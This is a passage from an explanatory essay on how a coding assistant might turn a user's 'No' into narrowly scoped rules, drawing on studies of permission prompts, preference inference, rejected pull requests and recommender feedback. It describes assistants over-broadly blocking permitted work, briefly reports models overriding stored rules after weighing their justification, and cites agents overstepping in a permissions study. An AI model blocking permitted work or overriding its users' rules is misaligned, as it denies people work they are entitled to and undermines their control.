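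*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives an idea of how common that fatigue is. Of the 16 people in its user study, 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away, and only three read the prompts carefully. The sample is tiny and the finding concerns approvals. A "No" may well be better evidence, because a person who clicks it when "Yes" is the quickest way to get on with the work has probably stopped to think. Yet the Android participants who denied almost everything suggest that "No" can become a reflex too, at least when it has no drawback for the user.

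Whether 84 per cent is good enough for a binding rule depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that asking the developer again costs her an interruption *k*, while blocking something she would have accepted costs her *L*. If her stored "no" still holds with probability *p*, blocking costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and asking always costs *k*. So blocking is cheaper only if

L < k / (1 − p)

At 84 per cent accuracy, a wrongly blocked suggestion must do less harm than about six interruptions. The limit is just under three interruptions at the Contextuals' 64 per cent, and about 31 at 96.8 per cent. These figures are rough stand-ins for *p*, because they mix approvals with denials. Even so, a library that would save the developer an hour is worth far more than avoiding six interruptions, while a decorative comment she has deleted before is worth less than avoiding one.

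### How filtering hides what people would reject

Data from the shopping platform Taobao, where users can mark items they don't want to see, show a quite different result. In *CONREC*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked how often a user's next rejection fell in the category that the user disliked most. It did so only 7 per cent of the time, and it fell in one of the top four disliked categories only 17 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, this would mean that past rejections barely predict future ones.

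The main problem is that Taobao had already acted on the past rejections. Once a user has rejected several similar items, the platform tends to filter out others like them, and she can't reject items she doesn't see. Suppose a shopper would reject nine in ten shoes but only one in a hundred other items. If the platform shows her 1,000 items, 100 of them shoes, she rejects 90 shoes and 9 other things, so shoes make up 91 per cent of her rejections. If a filter lets only one shoe into the 1,000, she rejects on average 0.9 shoes and about 10 other things, and the share drops to 8 per cent even though she dislikes shoes as much as before.

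When the researchers counted all rejections in the following seven days, the main disliked category covered 18 per cent and the top four covered 48 per cent. Some of this rise is probably automatic, because a week contains more rejections, so each category has more chances to appear. A better test of prediction controls for what the user saw. The team gave their model 20 items that had been on a user's screen on the same day, exactly one of which the user had rejected. The model picked the rejected item 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing and 34.5 per cent for the best earlier method.

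The model had to learn from both likes and dislikes, which proved difficult. When the researchers gave an existing model the users' positive history as well as their rejections, it identified 45 per cent fewer of the items that users went on to reject. Positive entries outnumbered negative ones by at least five to one, and the model gave too little weight to the negative ones. A coding assistant whose memory holds hundreds of accepted suggestions and three rejections could have the same problem.

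Many platforms use a cruder method and block the whole category after a rejection. Chen, Wu and colleagues argue that this often suppresses far too much. In their example, a user dislikes bulky shoes and wired headphones, and blocking by category would also remove shoes and headphones she might want. They don't measure how many welcome items such blocks remove, but the example resembles an assistant treating "not this date library" as "no outside code".

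Blocking an option also makes the block look correct, because it keeps out evidence against it. Once the assistant stops offering the library, the developer has no more offers to accept or reject, so someone who reads the record a year later will find one rejection and no acceptances. This is a reason to log what a rule has blocked as well as what the user has declined.

### A rejection as a choice among options

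Even a rule that perfectly predicts a user's choices may be a bad rule, because people sometimes approve actions they shouldn't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares rules that users write in advance with human approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a human explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped. A program that perfectly predicted those approvals would have allowed the same actions.

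To get from a click to what somebody wants, an assistant needs some model of how wants lead to clicks. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one that covers many kinds of feedback, from spoken instructions to switching a robot off. They treat each as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, which often nobody has listed. The probability that a person picks option *c*\* from the set *C* is

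P(c\* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c\*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option *c* in *C*. The function ψ translates an option into what the machine will then do, *r* is how much the person values that outcome, and β is how reliably they pick the better one. If β is zero they choose at random, and if it is very large they almost always choose the best option.

Someone deciding whether to switch off a robot, for instance, can press the button, which keeps the robot where it is, or leave it alone, which lets the robot carry on. If they press it, they seem to prefer a motionless robot to whatever it was about to do.

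The developer's prompt works in the same way. "Yes" leads to the library, and "No" leads to whatever the assistant does instead, which turned out to be a dozen lines of its own code. If β = 1 and she values that code 2 points more than the library, she clicks "No" with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if she values the library 2 points more. After a "No", an assistant that had considered these two cases equally likely should be 88 per cent sure that she preferred the assistant's code.

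If β grows without limit, the probabilities turn into a hard constraint:

r(ψ(No)) ≥ r(ψ(Yes))

A builder who makes a single click binding assumes that the user never clicks carelessly. Even if that's true, the click shows only that the user thought working without the library was at least as good as using it for those order dates. It doesn't show what the user would prefer for delivery times, the small script, or other libraries.

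Jeon and colleagues also cite research showing that people reward and punish a robot based on how its performance compares with their expectations. A user may therefore give a thumbs-down to a good answer from an assistant that is usually excellent. Jeon and colleagues add that people choose which type of feedback to give, so someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it. The developer could have typed a comment beside her "No" but didn't, perhaps because she had no alternative in mind or was busy.

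### When the assistant is wrong about the options

In the formula, the meaning of a click depends on what is in *C*. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

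The same can happen with a "No". Imagine that the developer expected the assistant to respond by offering a smaller library, while the assistant takes "No" to mean "write it yourself". Consider two explanations of what she wants, with a value for each outcome:

| Outcome | If she objects to outside code | If she only wants a smaller library |
|---|---|---|
| The library on offer | 0 | 1 |
| A smaller library | 0 | 3 |
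| Hand-written code | 2 | 0 |

The assistant assumes she chose between the library on offer and hand-written code. With β = 1, somebody who objects to outside code would then click "No" 88 per cent of the time, and somebody who wants a smaller library only 27 per cent. Starting from even odds, the assistant puts the probability that she objects to outside code at 77 per cent.

But she believed that she was choosing between two libraries. Somebody who objects to outside code would see no difference between them and click "No" half the time, while somebody who wants a smaller library would click it 88 per cent of the time. The chance that she objects to outside code is therefore only 36 per cent. The assistant raised its estimate when it should have lowered it, and a rule against outside code would block what she was hoping for.

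Freedman and colleagues tested wrong guesses about a person's options in simulations where people and robots crossed small grids that contained lava. These errors often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type. The average loss was by far the largest, at 2.06 points, when the robot wrongly thought the person could take the best route and also didn't know about some of the routes she did have. The two most similar types of error had average losses of 0.23 and roughly zero. In the worst cases, the person had picked the least bad of several poor routes, but the robot compared it with better routes she never had and concluded that she wanted to walk a long way through lava.

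These were simulations in which the researchers mostly drew the options at random, and the simulated people demonstrated routes rather than rejecting them. Still, a similar mistake could occur in coding. If the maintainers have abandoned the only date library on offer, the developer may settle for hand-written code. An assistant that assumes she considered every date library would wrongly conclude that she enjoys maintaining her own code.

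Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a generous set of options and checking it with the person. A simpler precaution is to state in the prompt what "No" will lead to, such as "No, write the code without a library". Offering more options changes what people choose. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people granted limited-scope permissions 3.5 times as often when the interface was built around such limits as when it offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". When a prompt has only two or three buttons, the answer partly reflects the designer's choice of buttons.

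### Whether choices reflect considered values

People can choose things they don't want, so an assistant can misread a choice even if it knows exactly what the options were. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

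The researchers model the user of a video or news feed as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as the person's real ones. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item automatically. System 2 can decide whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. If *p* is 0.9, a user who has had enough will still watch *p*/(1 − *p*) = 9 more videos on average before she gets the chance to stop. A platform that measures how long she stayed would conclude that she liked those nine videos.

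The model suggests that rejections are fairly good evidence of what a user values, though it is usually used to argue against trusting behaviour. In it, system 1, which is impulsive, can only keep the user watching, so leaving is always a decision by system 2, which is deliberate. By the same reasoning, a guest who pushes away a bowl of chips has probably thought about it more than one who takes another chip.

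This does not necessarily apply to every "no". The model describes feeds, where carrying on takes no effort. Closing a pop-up window is the effortless response, and people close useful security warnings in the same way as advertisements. So a designer has to consider which answer was easier. For the developer, it was probably "Yes", since "No" meant that the assistant had to find another way to do the job. Her "No" is therefore better evidence of a considered view than a dismissed pop-up, though she may still have clicked it because she was in a bad mood.

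*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection, which applies to careful choices too. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reasons. In the paper's account, people construct preferences when they need them, by evaluating the options in several respects and weighing these against each other.

Suppose the developer cares about saving time and about security. For a shop that handles customers' orders, she gives security more weight and declines the library. For a small script that only she will run, she gives time more weight and would accept it. Her values are the same in both projects. A rule that says "no date library" keeps the result of the weighing but drops the considerations that went into it, so it can't tell the assistant what she would want when the balance changes. (How to find out what those considerations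 were is a separate problem.)

A user may sometimes choose without preferring either option. Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue that two options can be good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. If the developer felt this way about convenience and independence, she still had to choose, and the assistant would be wrong to infer from her choice that she ranks independence higher.

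More clicks can't solve the problem by themselves either. The paper cites work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and errors equally well, including the absurd theory that a person always acts against her own preferences. An assistant therefore has to assume something about how people make mistakes. Tan, Carroll and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which means giving more weight to decisions they thought about for longer. A record could include how long a prompt stayed open before the user answered, but the user may have been away for some of that time.

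A builder can accept most of this objection and still write narrow rules. The same paper acknowledges that learning from preferences works reasonably well in limited settings, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade one consideration against another. An assistant can reasonably assume that the developer would weigh things in much the same way for the same package, in the same project, on a similar task. The objection becomes serious when the assistant applies the rule to situations where she would weigh them differently.

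### Rejection as an exercise of authority

One reply to these objections is that a rejection can bind because the decision was the user's to make, whether or not it reveals anything. If a dinner guest declines more wine, the host should stop pouring, even if the guest is being silly and would enjoy another glass. The web shop is the developer's project, so she is entitled to keep a library out of it even if her reason is bad or she has none.

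Tan, Carroll and colleagues' account allows for this. They count acts of will among the reasons people act on, and say that a good assistant respects a person's autonomy in hard choices instead of pretending to know which option is better. The reply is most convincing when the options can't be ranked. There is then no hidden preference for the assistant to discover, and since the question has to be settled somehow, her "no" settles it.

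The developer's authority clearly covers the current task. Once she has declined the installation, the assistant shouldn't try again with a slightly different command, however confidently it predicts that she would be happier with the library. Her authority also covers a stated prohibition such as "never install packages in this project", because by writing it she decided how to handle future cases.

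An inferred rule is different because she decided only about one install command, and a program or its designer extended that decision to next week's delivery times. They can defend the extension only by predicting that she would have decided the same way, so all the doubts about prediction apply again, including the 64 per cent figure for people who pay attention to circumstances. If the builder enforces the inferred rule as strictly as a stated prohibition, the builder is treating a guess as if it were her decision.

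Such a rule can even take authority away from her. The assistant would otherwise have to ask before installing anything, and she would decide each time, but under the rule it never asks her. Respecting her authority is a good reason not to nag her about the same library all afternoon, but over a longer period it tends to favour asking.

Every instruction needs some inference, as a defender of inferred rules could point out. If the developer types "don't install this library", the assistant still has to work out that she also means next month's version of it. An assistant that followed only the literal words would be useless, so a "no" can apply slightly beyond them. A reasonable way to limit this is to ask whether somebody could sensibly have given the same "no" and still objected to the inferred rule. Hardly anyone who declined a package would want the assistant to install it ten minutes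 later under another name. But many would object to a ban on all outside code, or on the same package in a different project.

Builders can avoid inferring a rule from a rejection by offering the rule as a separate answer on the prompt, such as "No, and don't offer this library again in this project". This works only if people read the button before they click it, so a short, narrow rule that names the library and the project is most likely to be what the user meant to choose.

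## Working out why the user said no and how widely the rule applies

Suppose the developer had typed her reason beside "No". She might have written that she doesn't trust the people who maintain this library, that she wants no outside code in a shop that handles orders, that she is about to give a demonstration and the packages have to stay as they are until it's over, or that she never lets an assistant install anything. On the day, the assistant should react to all four in the same way, by leaving the library out and writing the code itself. The reasons only call for different behaviour later:

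| Her reason | The rule it supports | May it offer the same library for next week's delivery times? | May it offer a different library in the shop? | May it offer the same library for her small script? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts the maintainers | Not this library | No | Yes | No |
| Wants no outside code near orders | Not in this project | No | No | Yes |
| About to give a demonstration | Not while I'm busy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
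| Never lets an assistant install things | Never | No | No | No |

A builder who assumes the user meant "never" when she was only busy gets all three answers wrong. If the builder assumes she meant "not in this project" when she actually distrusts the library's maintainers, the assistant will withhold other libraries she would have accepted, then offer her the rejected one in her next project.

### What people say when someone asks them

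*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's reasons in detail for a different kind of assistant, an agent that writes reports on scientific literature. Twenty computer scientists used the agent for five weeks, and the study later excluded one who had reused the same explanations. Before writing each report, the agent proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining ideas through analogies. Participants ticked the actions they wanted and gave a reason for every choice, which produced 8,103 decisions. They turned down about a third of the proposals.

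A language model sorted the reasons for rejection into categories, and an author who checked a sample agreed with 90 per cent of its labels. Without the test entries and the comments that were really endorsements, 2,283 reasons remain:

| Why the researcher rejected the action | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It narrowed the report too much | 394 | 17% |
| It had nothing to do with the question | 319 | 14% |
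| It was in the right area but missed what they were after | 293 | 13% |
| It went beyond what they needed | 257 | 11% |
| It wasn't worth adding | 224 | 10% |
| It had the wrong level of depth | 204 | 9% |
| It had the wrong format, tone or style | 193 | 8% |
| It rested on a factual mistake | 75 | 3% |
| It came too early in their work | 72 | 3% |
| They or their readers already knew it | 66 | 3% |
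| Other reasons | 186 | 8% |

The first four categories make up 55 per cent of the reasons, and all of them concern how the action fitted that particular question. One researcher turned down a comparison of benchmarks, saying "I want to see how to implement it". This is a poor basis for a rule against benchmarks, because the same person may want them for the next question. Objections to format, tone or style seem more likely to apply to later questions, but they account for only one reason in twelve. Reasons of the "not while I'm busy" kind, which the researchers worded as "right now" or "later", were rarer still.

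In 49 of the "other" cases, the researcher complained that the system had based a proposal on their research profile when the question was about something else. A rule with too wide a scope would cause a similar problem, because it would also apply a fact about a person where it isn't relevant.

These were optional additions to a report, and users lost nothing by turning one down, so the shares may be quite different for software. Still, the answers show how much a reason can depend on circumstances the system has no information about. Five months later, 18 of the researchers answered four of their old questions again. Balepur and colleagues measured agreement between the old and new choices using macro-F1, a score that gives acceptances and rejections equal weight, and got 0.67, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. One person had first wanted a report to open with definitions of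 fall detection because they suited the intended audience, but later declined the definitions because he or she already knew what a fall was. A rule with the condition "when the report is for other people" would have fitted both answers.

### When nobody gives a reason

Developers often reject a coding agent's work without saying why. On sites such as GitHub, an agent submits its changes as a *pull request*, a proposal that the project's maintainers either merge into the code or close. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five coding agents and 109 from human developers. Nobody had explained the rejection in 67.9 per cent of them.

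The known reasons for rejecting the agents' pull requests often had little to do with the proposals. In 9.2 per cent of the agents' rejected pull requests, another solution had already been chosen, and in 7.5 per cent the discussion had become inactive. The agent Devin closes its own pull requests after a week of inactivity, which helps explain why inactivity accounted for 32.1 per cent of its rejections. Maintainers objected to the design in only 0.9 per cent of the agents' rejected pull requests. Nakashima and colleagues caution that so few explained cases can't support strong claims about differences between groups.

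Two other studies of the same collection of pull requests also found that many rejections had no clear reason. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, left out pull requests without human comments, which should make reasons easier to find. Of 353 rejections, 35.7 per cent were clear failures by the agent, such as code that failed its tests, and 31.2 per cent had to do with the project's workflow, such as duplicates. The other 33.1 per cent had no visible reason. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, looked only at bug fixes. Of 306 rejected fixes, 151 had no clear reason, 53 had lapsed through inactivity, and just 8 were classed as "wrong approach".

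So if a program treated every closed pull request as a rule against the approach in it, the evidence would clearly support the rule in 8 of those 306 cases. Some of the 151 with no stated reason may also support it, but nobody can tell which. The participants in the report-writing study gave a reason each time because the researchers asked for one, and a builder could easily do the same by adding a comment field beside "No".

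### How much repeated rejections reveal

If the user gives no reason, repeated rejections can make some reasons more likely than others. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any study. Suppose there are three types of user. Some always dislike the library, some decide according to the task, and some decline only when they're busy. Before any rejection, a builder gives these types the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. They decline an offer with probability 0.95, 0.5 and 0.2. After *n* rejections, the chance that the user belongs to a type with weight *w* and probability *q* is

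P(type | *n* rejections) = *wq*ⁿ / Σ *wq*ⁿ

where the sum runs over all three types. For one rejection, the three products are 0.19, 0.25 and 0.06. They add up to 0.5, so the chance that she always dislikes the library is 0.19 / 0.5 = 0.38.

| Rejections | Always dislikes it | Depends on the task | Declines only when busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
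| 3 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

One rejection almost doubles the chance of a general dislike, but "depends on the task" is still the most likely explanation. It takes five rejections to push the chance of a general dislike above 90 per cent. The probability that she would also decline the next offer is 64 per cent after one rejection and 82 per cent after three. By the comparison in the previous section, blocking the offer after one rejection is better than asking again only if wrongly withholding a library would harm her less than about three interruptions. After three rejections, the threshold rises to about six interruptions.

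The table assumes that each rejection comes from a new situation. If all three came from date formatting, on different days, a user who decides by task would have declined all three or none. The probability of three rejections under that explanation is then 0.5 instead of 0.125, and the chance of a general dislike is only 0.40. Three clicks in one afternoon on one task count as a single decision, so the chance of a general dislike stays at 0.38. A count of rejections is therefore not much use unless the record also shows where each came from.

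One acceptance can undo most of this evidence. If she declines three times and then accepts once, the chance that she always dislikes the library falls from 0.73 to 0.21, because someone who always dislikes it accepts only one time in twenty. If the assistant banned the library after the third rejection, she would never get to make that fourth choice.

The result also depends on the starting weights. The reasons in the report-writing study suggest that general dislikes may be less common than one in five. With a weight of 0.05 for "always" and 0.65 for "depends on the task", three rejections in three different situations raise the chance of a general dislike to only 0.34.

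### Why the builder has to write the scope down

Storing the user's words and letting the model decide when they apply can lead it to apply them too widely. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied feedback that states its own scope, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". They put 100 pieces of feedback into a small model's prompt, one at a time, with an instruction to apply each only where it was relevant. On a scale where 0 means no change in behaviour, the feedback changed the model's answers by 0.68 where it applied and by 0.50 where it didn't. Telling the model to reason about relevance first halved the unwanted change to 0.25, but also cut the wanted change to 0.40.

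Their own method did better, with 0.56 and 0.15. The researchers had GPT-4 write requests that the feedback covers and near misses that only look relevant, then added unrelated requests from an existing collection. They trained the model to change its answers only where the feedback applied. For the feedback "answer Python coding questions with code only", one near miss asked whether Python or Julia was more popular for language processing. Builders can use near misses to test a rule without training a model. For a ban on date libraries in the web shop, a near miss would be the developer asking which date libraries exist. If the rule stops the assistant from answering, it is worded too broadly.

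In the same year, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tried to infer both the preference and its scope from edits. They called the general framework PRELUDE and their method CIPHER. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, combines the preferences it inferred from them into one description, and has the model write with that description in mind. The user then edits the result. If the edits are substantial, a language model has to state the preference that best explains them, and CIPHER stores the answer together with that document. The aim is to keep the user's total editing low:

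Σ Δ(yₜ, y′ₜ)

where yₜ is the assistant's text in round *t*, y′ₜ is the user's edited version, and Δ counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions between them.

Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. Gao and colleagues also tried learning a single preference to cover every kind of document. This helped somewhat with emails, but with summaries the user had to edit 20 to 35 per cent more than if the assistant had learned nothing. The user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia articles and playful stories for news aimed at children, so a single style was often badly wrong.

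That user was mostly simulated by GPT-4, with one fixed preference for each source of documents. Each preference therefore had a definite scope, which depended only on the document's source. The developer, by contrast, may have declined the library for two reasons at once, or for one she couldn't put into words.

Newer models still have trouble with scope. *PairPref* (2026) gave eight models the same request and the same user preference in two situations, only one of which called for the preference. The models used it in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of the pairs, and both answers were appropriate in at most 18.3 per cent. *BenchPreS* (2026) found that models applied stored preferences where they didn't belong up to 86 per cent of the time, and that telling them to be selective reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Models also struggle to infer context-dependent preferences from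 past sessions. In *CUPID* (2025), less than half of what each of the ten models inferred was correct. These tests cover preferences in general, but nothing suggests that models would be more careful with a rejection such as "she declined a date library".

### From corrections to scoped rules

*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) is a more recent attempt to produce rules that state when they apply. It describes a system that reads the logs of an agent's sessions and turns the user's corrections into instructions. These instructions are notes for the model to read, and nothing enforces them, but the system's method for setting their scope would also suit a binding rule.

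It first groups the corrections into chains. After each piece of work by the agent, a program classifies the user's next message as a correction, an acceptance or a new request. The program looks for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and passes unclear cases to a language model. A chain consists of one person's corrections in one conversation, and ends when that person accepts the result.

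Grouping a rejection with the turns that follow it matters because users often explain a rule's scope later. In one possible case, the developer declines the install command and types "no packages". The assistant writes long, fragile code instead, and she adds that packages are fine as long as they don't touch order data. She then accepts the next version. If the assistant took a rule from her first message alone, it would ban all packages and miss the exception she gave later.

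Next, a language model compiles the chain into a directive, such as "Do not install packages for code that handles order data", and labels it as a rule about format or content. The system loads formatting rules at the start of every session, because a search for stored rules similar in meaning to the request will rarely find them. For example, a rule about currency symbols doesn't resemble a question about a particular company's revenue.

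The compiler then finds the point in the log where the agent could have avoided the mistake if it had known the rule, and stores the situation at that point as the rule's trigger. For the date library, that is just before the install command. In later sessions, the system compares the agent's current situation, including the tools it has used so far, with the stored triggers and adds a rule when its trigger matches. A trigger mainly determines when a rule is relevant. Work on the small script could reach a very similar point, so a rule meant only for the web shop needs to name the shop in its text.

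A further step removes duplicate rules, merges rules that agree, and replaces a person's earlier rule when they give a newer one. For example, if the developer later allows packages for order data, that permission replaces her earlier ban.

When two people disagree, the system keeps both rules and chooses between them each time one is needed. If one of the two is using the agent, that person's rule applies. Otherwise the system follows the rule backed by more corrections, or neither if there is no majority. This works well for matters of taste, such as which revenue figure an analyst wants to see. It would be less suitable for a web shop that several people work on, where one person's dislike of outside code and another's preference for it would affect the same files. Counting corrections also gives more weight to whoever corrects the agent most often.

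Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested the system on DC-Bench, a set of 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. Each scenario supplies corrections about one company and then tests the agent on another. The tools return fixed results, and a language model scores the agent's output against a checklist. Agents with the full system complied 95 per cent of the time on average over five runs. Agents with plain retrieval, which cuts the logs into pieces and fetches the most similar ones, complied 55 per cent of the time, and agents with no memory 10 per cent.

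The eight scenarios on scope are the most relevant. An agent with no memory scored 50 per cent on them, because doing nothing is correct whenever a rule doesn't apply. Plain retrieval scored 65 per cent and the full system scored 96 per cent. One scenario required the agent not to extend a rule to a case where it would do harm. The agent with no memory passed every time, while three intermediate versions of the system failed every time. Remembering more made those versions worse, and only the full system corrected this.

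These results are good, but the system's own authors wrote the test scenarios and scoring checklists, and adapted two of the rival systems themselves. They acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effects of compiling, triggers and conflict resolution, since the full version differs from earlier ones in several ways at once. Another limit for rejection rules is that the authors supplied the corrections in words, whereas a bare click on "No" would give the compiler very little information.

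The reason for a rule can be useful even if the model never sees it. The builder uses it to decide that the rule covers order data and nothing else, and keeps it in the record for whoever reviews the rule later. The model may need only the resulting rule. When the study added a one-sentence justification to each rule, compliance stayed the same or fell slightly, apparently because the model sometimes evaluated the justification and overrode the rule.

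### Choosing a scope

When the reason for a rejection is missing or unclear, a builder can write the narrowest rule that fits, wait for more rejections, or ask the user. Zhou and colleagues' system doesn't apply feedback until its scope is resolved, which is safe but means the user has to repeat herself.

Even the narrowest rule must be broad enough to apply again, so it can't be limited to one function on one day. A workable version specifies what the user declined, in which project and for what kind of task, and widens one of these only when a new rejection falls outside it. The developer's first rejection would give the rule "don't use this library for date formatting in the web shop". If she also declines the library for delivery times, the task condition can be dropped. If she then declines it in her small script, the project condition can be dropped too. Declining a charting package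 in the shop would instead suggest a rule about outside code in that project. If she accepts something that a proposed wider rule would have excluded, the assistant should not widen the rule.

With narrow rules, users have to repeat themselves. In this example, she says no three times before the assistant stops offering the library altogether, which would irritate her if she had meant "never". But she would at least notice these offers, unlike the ones the assistant would withhold under a wider rule.

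Waiting for a threshold has a similar drawback. Cursor's code reviewer, Bugbot, works roughly this way. Its learned rules start as candidates. Bugbot activates them as evidence accumulates and can switch them off if developers keep reacting badly. Zhao reports that the feature was on in more than 110,000 repositories and had generated more than 44,000 rules. That is about four rules for every ten repositories, so most had none at that point, although some may have only just started using it.

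Waiting for three refusals before inferring a general ban makes the ban less likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 users, a mix of the three types, are each offered the library in three different situations. Of these, 500 decline the first offer, and a general ban at that point would be wrong for 310 of them, who either decide by task or were merely busy. Only 236 decline all three offers, and a ban would be wrong for 65 of those. The drawback is that 171 people who always dislike the library have to decline it two more times. That seems acceptable for something a code reviewer does every day, but for a library that comes up twice a year, the rule would come too late to be much use.

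Asking the user can settle the matter at once. The question is about as disruptive as one repeated offer, so it is worth asking if it prevents a single repeat, but it is wasted if the subject never comes up again. After a click on "No", the assistant already needs to ask whether to keep the answer as a rule, so the builder can put the scope into the same question, with answers such as "Just this time", "Not this library in this project", "No outside packages in this project" and "Ask me later". Busy people tend to pick whichever answer dismisses the prompt, so "Just this time" should be the easiest one to choose.

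The question should also be about the specific case. Balepur and colleagues asked participants to write five general rules for their ideal assistant, then had GPT-5 use these to predict what each person would select. The predictions scored 0.60, compared with 0.63 for five rules that GPT-5 had inferred from the person's past choices and 0.68 for the past choices themselves. Both sets of rules left out much of the information in people's choices. A builder who asks the developer for her policy on outside code may get a sincere answer that she wouldn't follow. She can answer more reliably if the assistant names the library and the project. The assistant should also store her original rejection with the rule.

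## Making the assistant follow the rule

Suppose the developer's rejection has become the narrow rule "don't use this library for date formatting in the web shop". Saving the rule doesn't stop the assistant from offering the library again. The system also has to apply the rule at the right moment, and services that collect rejections often do this badly.

### What happens after people press the button

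In 2022, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published an audit of the buttons YouTube viewers can use to reject videos. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. The button looked the same to everyone who had it, but each volunteer's randomly assigned group determined what a click sent to YouTube: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", "Remove from watch history" or, in the control group, nothing. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 volunteers rejected 30,314 videos. Research assistants then compared about 44,000 pairs of a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later, and marked the later video as unwanted if the two were too similar.

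Mozilla's *Does this button work?* found that YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, compared with sending no feedback. "Remove from watch history" prevented 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent.

YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, The Independent reported. According to the technology news site Mezha.Media, the company also explained that "Not interested" removes one video and that the channel button applies to one channel. The dispute is partly about scope. Mozilla counted similar videos as failures, although it conceded that one rejection may not justify suppressing a whole topic.

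A fairer test of the channel button is whether YouTube recommends the same channel again. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* found that about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations in the control group came from the channel of a rejected video, and that "Don't recommend channel" reduced this to about 0.1 per cent. Roughly a quarter of these recommendations therefore remained, even though the scope of the user's instruction was obvious. Some volunteers may have watched the channel again in the meantime, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case. Deccan Herald pointed out that the volunteers weren't typical YouTube users, but random assignment still makes the groups comparable.

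A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), got a much better result for "Not interested". Each of its 139 simulated viewers watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then used a single method 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. On average, "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of the topic's videos from the homepage. No method had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

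The simulated viewers pressed the button up to 40 times about one topic and did nothing else, which may explain much of the difference from Mozilla's 11 per cent. The Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each and went on using YouTube normally. Liu and colleagues also found that "Don't recommend channel" kept out nearly all the blocked channels but removed only 49 per cent of the videos on the topic, because videos from other channels replaced them. Forty-four per cent of the American adults surveyed didn't know the most effective button existed.

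Rejecting a topic on TikTok worked, but often not for long. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, trained accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts to compare reactions from the same starting point. Skipping the topic reduced it, and pressing "Not Interested" usually reduced it more. But when accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again, it came to dominate many of their feeds. TikTok could reasonably treat the renewed watching as a change of mind, but an assistant has to follow a binding rule until somebody changes it.

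### Why a model proposes rejected options again

An AI assistant can at least read a written record of what the user declined. *Visible but Not Avoided* (Chen, Chen and Vong, 2026) tested whether language models avoid options that such a record marks as rejected. In the experiment, an automatic test rather than a user rejected the options.

The models had to improve an AI agent that operates phone apps from screenshots. In each round, a model chose one of 40 edits from a catalogue, such as a change to the agent's instructions or to how it sees the screen. A program applied the edit, tested the agent on 60 items, and kept the edit if accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. The program then added the result to a history that the model received before its next choice. Because every edit had its own name, the researchers could identify repeats exactly.

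Three openly available models, Gemma-4, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3-VL-32B, each ran 12 loops of 30 rounds. Repeating an edit on an unchanged agent wasted a round, because the program already had the result. Such repeats took up 28 per cent of Qwen's valid rounds, 32 per cent of Gemma's and 63 per cent of Mistral's. In half the loops, the history showed only the last eight attempts, so it didn't always include the edit being repeated. But in 329 of 924 opportunities, the models chose an edit that was marked as rejected in the history they were shown.

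The researchers also ran a simpler test, which would have missed the problem on its own. They showed each model 8 or 16 rejected edits, most of which they had picked at random, and asked for a new one. Gemma and Qwen never chose a rejected edit in their 60 attempts, and Mistral did in only 5 of 60.

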